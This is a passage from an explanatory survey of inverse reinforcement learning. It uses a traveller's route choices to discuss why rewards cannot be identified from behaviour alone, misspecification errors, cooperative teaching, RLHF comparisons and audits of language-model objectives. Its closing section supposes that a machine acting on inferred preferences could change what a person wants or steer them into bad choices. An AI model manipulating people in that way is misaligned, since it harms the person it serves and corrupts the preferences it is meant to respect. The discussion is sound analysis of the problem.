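Further observations can separate some of these explanations. If we tell the traveller that the roadworks have ended and the traveller switches to s-b-t, the mistaken belief was probably the reason. A toll on s→a should change the route of someone who compares costs, but perhaps not of someone who acts from habit. But no test of behaviour can expose opposite costs, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, which limits how well we can predict the agent's actions in a changed environment.

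### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a general argument. They call any rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. A person's planner includes all their biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so more data can't help. The observer's task is to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward.

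The observed behaviour cannot rule out any reward, because a planner that ignores the reward could have produced it. A machine acting for the person then has no safe policy. Everitt and colleagues had already proved that every policy has some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

The obvious response is Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Running the planner on the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that:

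- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the best next action.
- The person loses 1 for whatever they actually do, and the planner picks the worst next action.

Suppose the five-edge traveller would go straight from b to t. One absurd explanation of the traveller's behaviour is that s→a, a→t and b→t each cost 0, the other two edges each cost 1, and the traveller looks only at the next edge. Under this explanation the traveller never makes a mistake, but if we reverse both the costs and the planner, every step is a mistake.

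The same reversal works on a sensible answer. It adds only two minus signs to the program, so we can't distinguish a person's true reward from its exact opposite by preferring short programs.

The remaining step is to show that a sensible answer is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible planner has to include the strength of each human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind. A sensible answer therefore seems to need information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

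The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code.

An analyst can detect potential shifts by observing a traveller in enough different settings, but that doesn't resolve the ambiguity here. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, explains why this ambiguity matters by comparing it with physics. We can use either of two physical theories if they will always make the same predictions, but two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can still require opposite actions from someone trying to help.

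### Assumptions that narrow the answer

We constantly judge what other people want and where they go wrong, and our judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. One example might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out costs opposite to those their behaviour suggests.

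The route methods already make stronger assumptions than this. They fix the planner in advance, and many also start from prior costs. These assumptions are reasonable for a commute, because we know a lot about why people drive to work. They are harder to justify when we don't already know roughly what people want.

If we know the reward, we can use behaviour to study the planner instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players. They want to win the game, so where they serve shows what they believe about their chances. Similarly, if we knew the five-edge traveller only wanted to save time, taking s-a-t would suggest a mistaken belief or a habit.

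Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, used a known reward to infer what drivers fail to notice. Their simulated drivers crossed a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice, where the car slipped sideways with probability 0.4. A driver who overlooks the ice will drive over it. Standard IRL assumes that the driver saw the ice, so the risk has to be explained by a different reward, such as one with a smaller penalty for crashing.

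The team simulated 1,000 drivers and gave the method 125 trips from each. The method estimated a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a car is so high that even drivers with that tendency usually watch for cars, so the bias rarely shows in their behaviour.

Some researchers infer both the reward and part of the planner. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others, whereas the Google Maps model used the same ten-step horizon everywhere. The table shows how often the most likely action under the state-dependent model was the one the person took, in episodes not used for training.

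| Simulated task | People | Unlimited foresight | Varying foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road on foot | 52 | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking on a highway | 47 | 62.9% | 71.8% |

The inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement seems to come mostly from a better planner. The inferred foresight also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness, which is some evidence that it measures something real. But nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the model found them.

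### Which errors do harm?

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so analysts need to know which errors they can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied three common models: one that assumes optimal behaviour, the maximum-entropy model, and the Boltzmann model, which generalises the junction-by-junction model in the section on taxi drivers.

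| Error in the assumed planner | What the analyst can still rely on |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount of noise | The full ranking of policies, in the maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models |
| Wrong pattern of noise, but the best action is still the most likely | The best policy, in the Boltzmann model |
| Assuming optimal behaviour when people make mistakes | Nothing guaranteed |
| Wrong discount factor | Nothing guaranteed, in any of the three models |
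| Wrong idea of where actions lead | Nothing guaranteed, in any of the three models |

Assuming the wrong amount of noise only rescales the inferred costs, as we saw with the taxi drivers. The error matters only when the analyst compares those costs with something on a known scale, such as a toll.

A wrong discount factor can cause larger errors. Suppose the traveller receives a voucher worth 90 on entering node a and a bill for 100 one step later, on leaving it. If the traveller discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, the voucher and the bill cancel and don't affect the choice of route. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.91 expects them to add 1 to the cost of every route through a. When the traveller doesn't avoid a, the analyst wrongly infers a liking for it worth 1. If the voucher and the bill were a thousand times larger, the inferred liking would be worth 1,000.

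Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large such errors can be. They define a distance between two rewards that is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, an analyst can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5.

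They also prove that almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. Suppose one traveller finds s-a-t cheaper than s-b-t by 0.01, and another finds it more expensive by the same amount. If these are the only two routes, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the first traveller takes s-a-t on 50.25% of trips and the second on 49.75%. It would take about 160,000 trips to tell reliably which route either traveller prefers, and a tiny error in the model could reverse the inferred preference.

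These are worst cases, and some matter less in practice. A traveller whose preference is worth only 0.01 loses very little if we get it backwards. Skalse and Abate also suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the worst errors. In 2022, Hong and colleagues proved the more hopeful result that, under a technical condition, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that the proof leaves open whether the condition usually holds.

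The discount factor is probably a minor concern for road trips, because most are short. An analyst is more likely to be wrong about what drivers know or which roads they can use. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that misjudging a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. An analyst might make this mistake with the ships that were too deep for the Øresund.

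### How people choose roads and tours

Travellers often don't take the fastest route. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* compared eight weeks of GPS records with a model's predicted fastest routes. About 34% of trips matched the fastest route exactly, and allowing for a 10% difference raised this to about 40%. These figures may overstate how well the model predicts people's choices, because many trips were short and had few alternatives.

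The other trips aren't necessarily mistakes. Cyclists in Lyon take detours to use roads that suit them, including a riverbank closed to cars, according to *Implicit GPS-based bicycle route choice model*. *Effect of the Street Environment on Walking Behavior* studied 219 short walks in the Chinese city of Dalian. Of these, 66% followed the shortest route, 71% followed the route with the fewest turns, and 56% did both. The routes alone don't show whether the 40 people (18%) who did neither wanted something else, such as shade or a shop window, or didn't know a better way.

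Experiments with tours avoid this problem because the researchers set the goal. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) asked 28 people to find short tours through 28 sets of points and told them how long their tours were. The tours were close to optimal. *Planning Your Route* reviews earlier experiments in which the time people needed grew in proportion to the number of points, while the gap between their tours and the shortest possible ones grew very slowly.

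According to *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics*, people achieve this by using simple rules, such as going to the nearest point they haven't visited, rather than by comparing all the tours. As in the four-city example, an analyst who assumes the driver is optimal can mistake the effects of such a rule for preferences, even when the tour is good.

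Such experiments could help analysts choose a better model of how real drivers plan, but analysts would have to assume that people plan a working day the way they connect points in an experiment. That is uncertain, since a delivery driver knows the streets and may have a company route to follow.

### Teaching the machine

In the methods so far, the person doesn't know or care that anyone is trying to learn from their behaviour. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person and a robot work together. Both act to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The researchers showed that the person can sometimes do better by teaching the robot than by doing the task as well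 as possible.

Suppose a traveller has an assistant that will plan the next ten trips from s to t. All roads are open today, but b→t will close after today for ten days, which leaves a choice between s-a-t and a taxi. The assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to be one of two types.

| Option | Cost if the traveller tolerates a | Cost if the traveller hates a |
|---|---|---|
| s-b-t (today only) | 5 | 5 |
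| s-a-t | 5.5 | 9 |
| Taxi | 7 | 7 |

If only today's trip mattered, either type would take s-b-t, so the assistant would learn nothing about the traveller's type. It would then book taxis, because s-a-t costs 7.25 on average. A traveller who tolerates a can avoid this by taking s-a-t today. The trip costs 0.5 more than s-b-t, but the assistant learns the traveller's type from it, which saves 1.5 on each of the next ten trips.

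The lesson works only if the assistant knows that the traveller may be teaching. An analyst who assumed ordinary cost-minimising behaviour would wrongly conclude that s-a-t was cheaper than s-b-t for this traveller. So even with a cooperative traveller, the assistant still needs a planner model that describes how the traveller's actions depend on the traveller's costs, including how the traveller teaches.

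### Asking people to compare

We can also ask people which of two options they prefer. A common model of their answers applies the maximum-entropy formula to those two options. With the prior costs of the five-edge example, it predicts that the traveller would prefer s-b-t to s-a-t 88% of the time. Developers of language models use similar comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then favours answers with a high predicted reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) contrasts this with IRL, which learns from demonstrations.

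With comparisons, people don't have to find the best route themselves, and they can judge routes they would never take. But their answers depend on what they believe, so a traveller who thinks there are roadworks on b→t may still say that s-a-t is better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. Someone who always named the worse option would also give the same answers as someone with the opposite preferences.

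Still, it is easier to assume that people answer sincerely than that they plan perfectly, and we can check their answers and routes against each other. If the traveller takes s-a-t but says "I just want the fastest route", a mistaken belief or a habit becomes more likely than a dislike of the road through b.

### Inferring what a language model was trained to do

Researchers also apply IRL to language models, where they can know the true reward because they can choose it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with a reward for avoiding toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward by comparing text from before and after training.

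The reward recovered from the 70-million-parameter model correctly classified 84.15% of test sentences as toxic or harmless, and the reward recovered from the 410-million-parameter model correctly classified 88.52%. The task was easier than finding an unknown objective, because the team chose toxic and harmless sentences for the comparison. An auditor who didn't suspect that the training was about toxicity might not have known what to compare.

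The inferred reward was also not unique. For the smaller model, eight versions of it classified the sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Part of this difference may not matter, since adding a constant to every score can turn a punishment into a smaller reward without changing how the sentences rank. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as useful because it shows the range of possible objectives. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) makes this range explicit by inferring a probability distribution over objectives.

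For a language model, we also know more about the planner than we do for a person. *IR³* (2026) assumes that training multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. If training triples the odds of one answer against another, the first answer's inferred reward is log 3 ≈ 1.1 higher. The inference is reliable only if training followed this formula closely. If training stopped early or went wrong, the inferred reward would reflect what the model learned, which may differ from the reward the developers used.

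### Where the parallel with routes breaks down

Value learning has the same two difficulties as route problems. Several objectives can fit the same behaviour, and the inferred objective depends on the planner the analyst assumes. In both, an analyst can sometimes avoid the first difficulty by asking a narrower question. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that some predictions about a changed environment are the same for every reward that fits the data.

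The survey also describes a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues. They inferred buyers' preferences from a period when taxes on new cars were high, then used them to simulate lower taxes on cars and higher ones on fuel. They predicted that this could cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most Danes better off. The emissions prediction only requires the model to predict what people will do, but the claim that people would be better off also assumes that the inferred preferences are what people really want. Armstrong and Mindermann question that assumption.

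Other features of route problems don't carry over so easily. A road map shows the analyst every route a driver could have taken. When someone stays in a job, we usually don't know which other jobs they could have had, or which ones they thought about.

The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its edges, but many things that people value don't add up in this way. A parent who spends Saturday with one child may feel that Sunday belongs to the other, so the value of Sunday's choice depends on Saturday's. We can keep costs additive by including facts about the past in the current state, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Twenty such facts would turn each node of the graph into more than a million nodes.

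Most route methods also assume that the costs exist beforehand and that measuring them doesn't change them. This is doubtful even on roads, since drivers follow their apps and Amazon's tours follow the company's zone codes. A machine that acts on what it has inferred about a person may influence that person much more. It could make its task easier by changing what the person wants, or by leading them into situations where they choose badly.

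Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a way to define the second kind of influence. A machine may be manipulating someone if it pushes them towards situations where their behaviour serves their own reward poorly. But we would already have to know the person's reward to apply this test.
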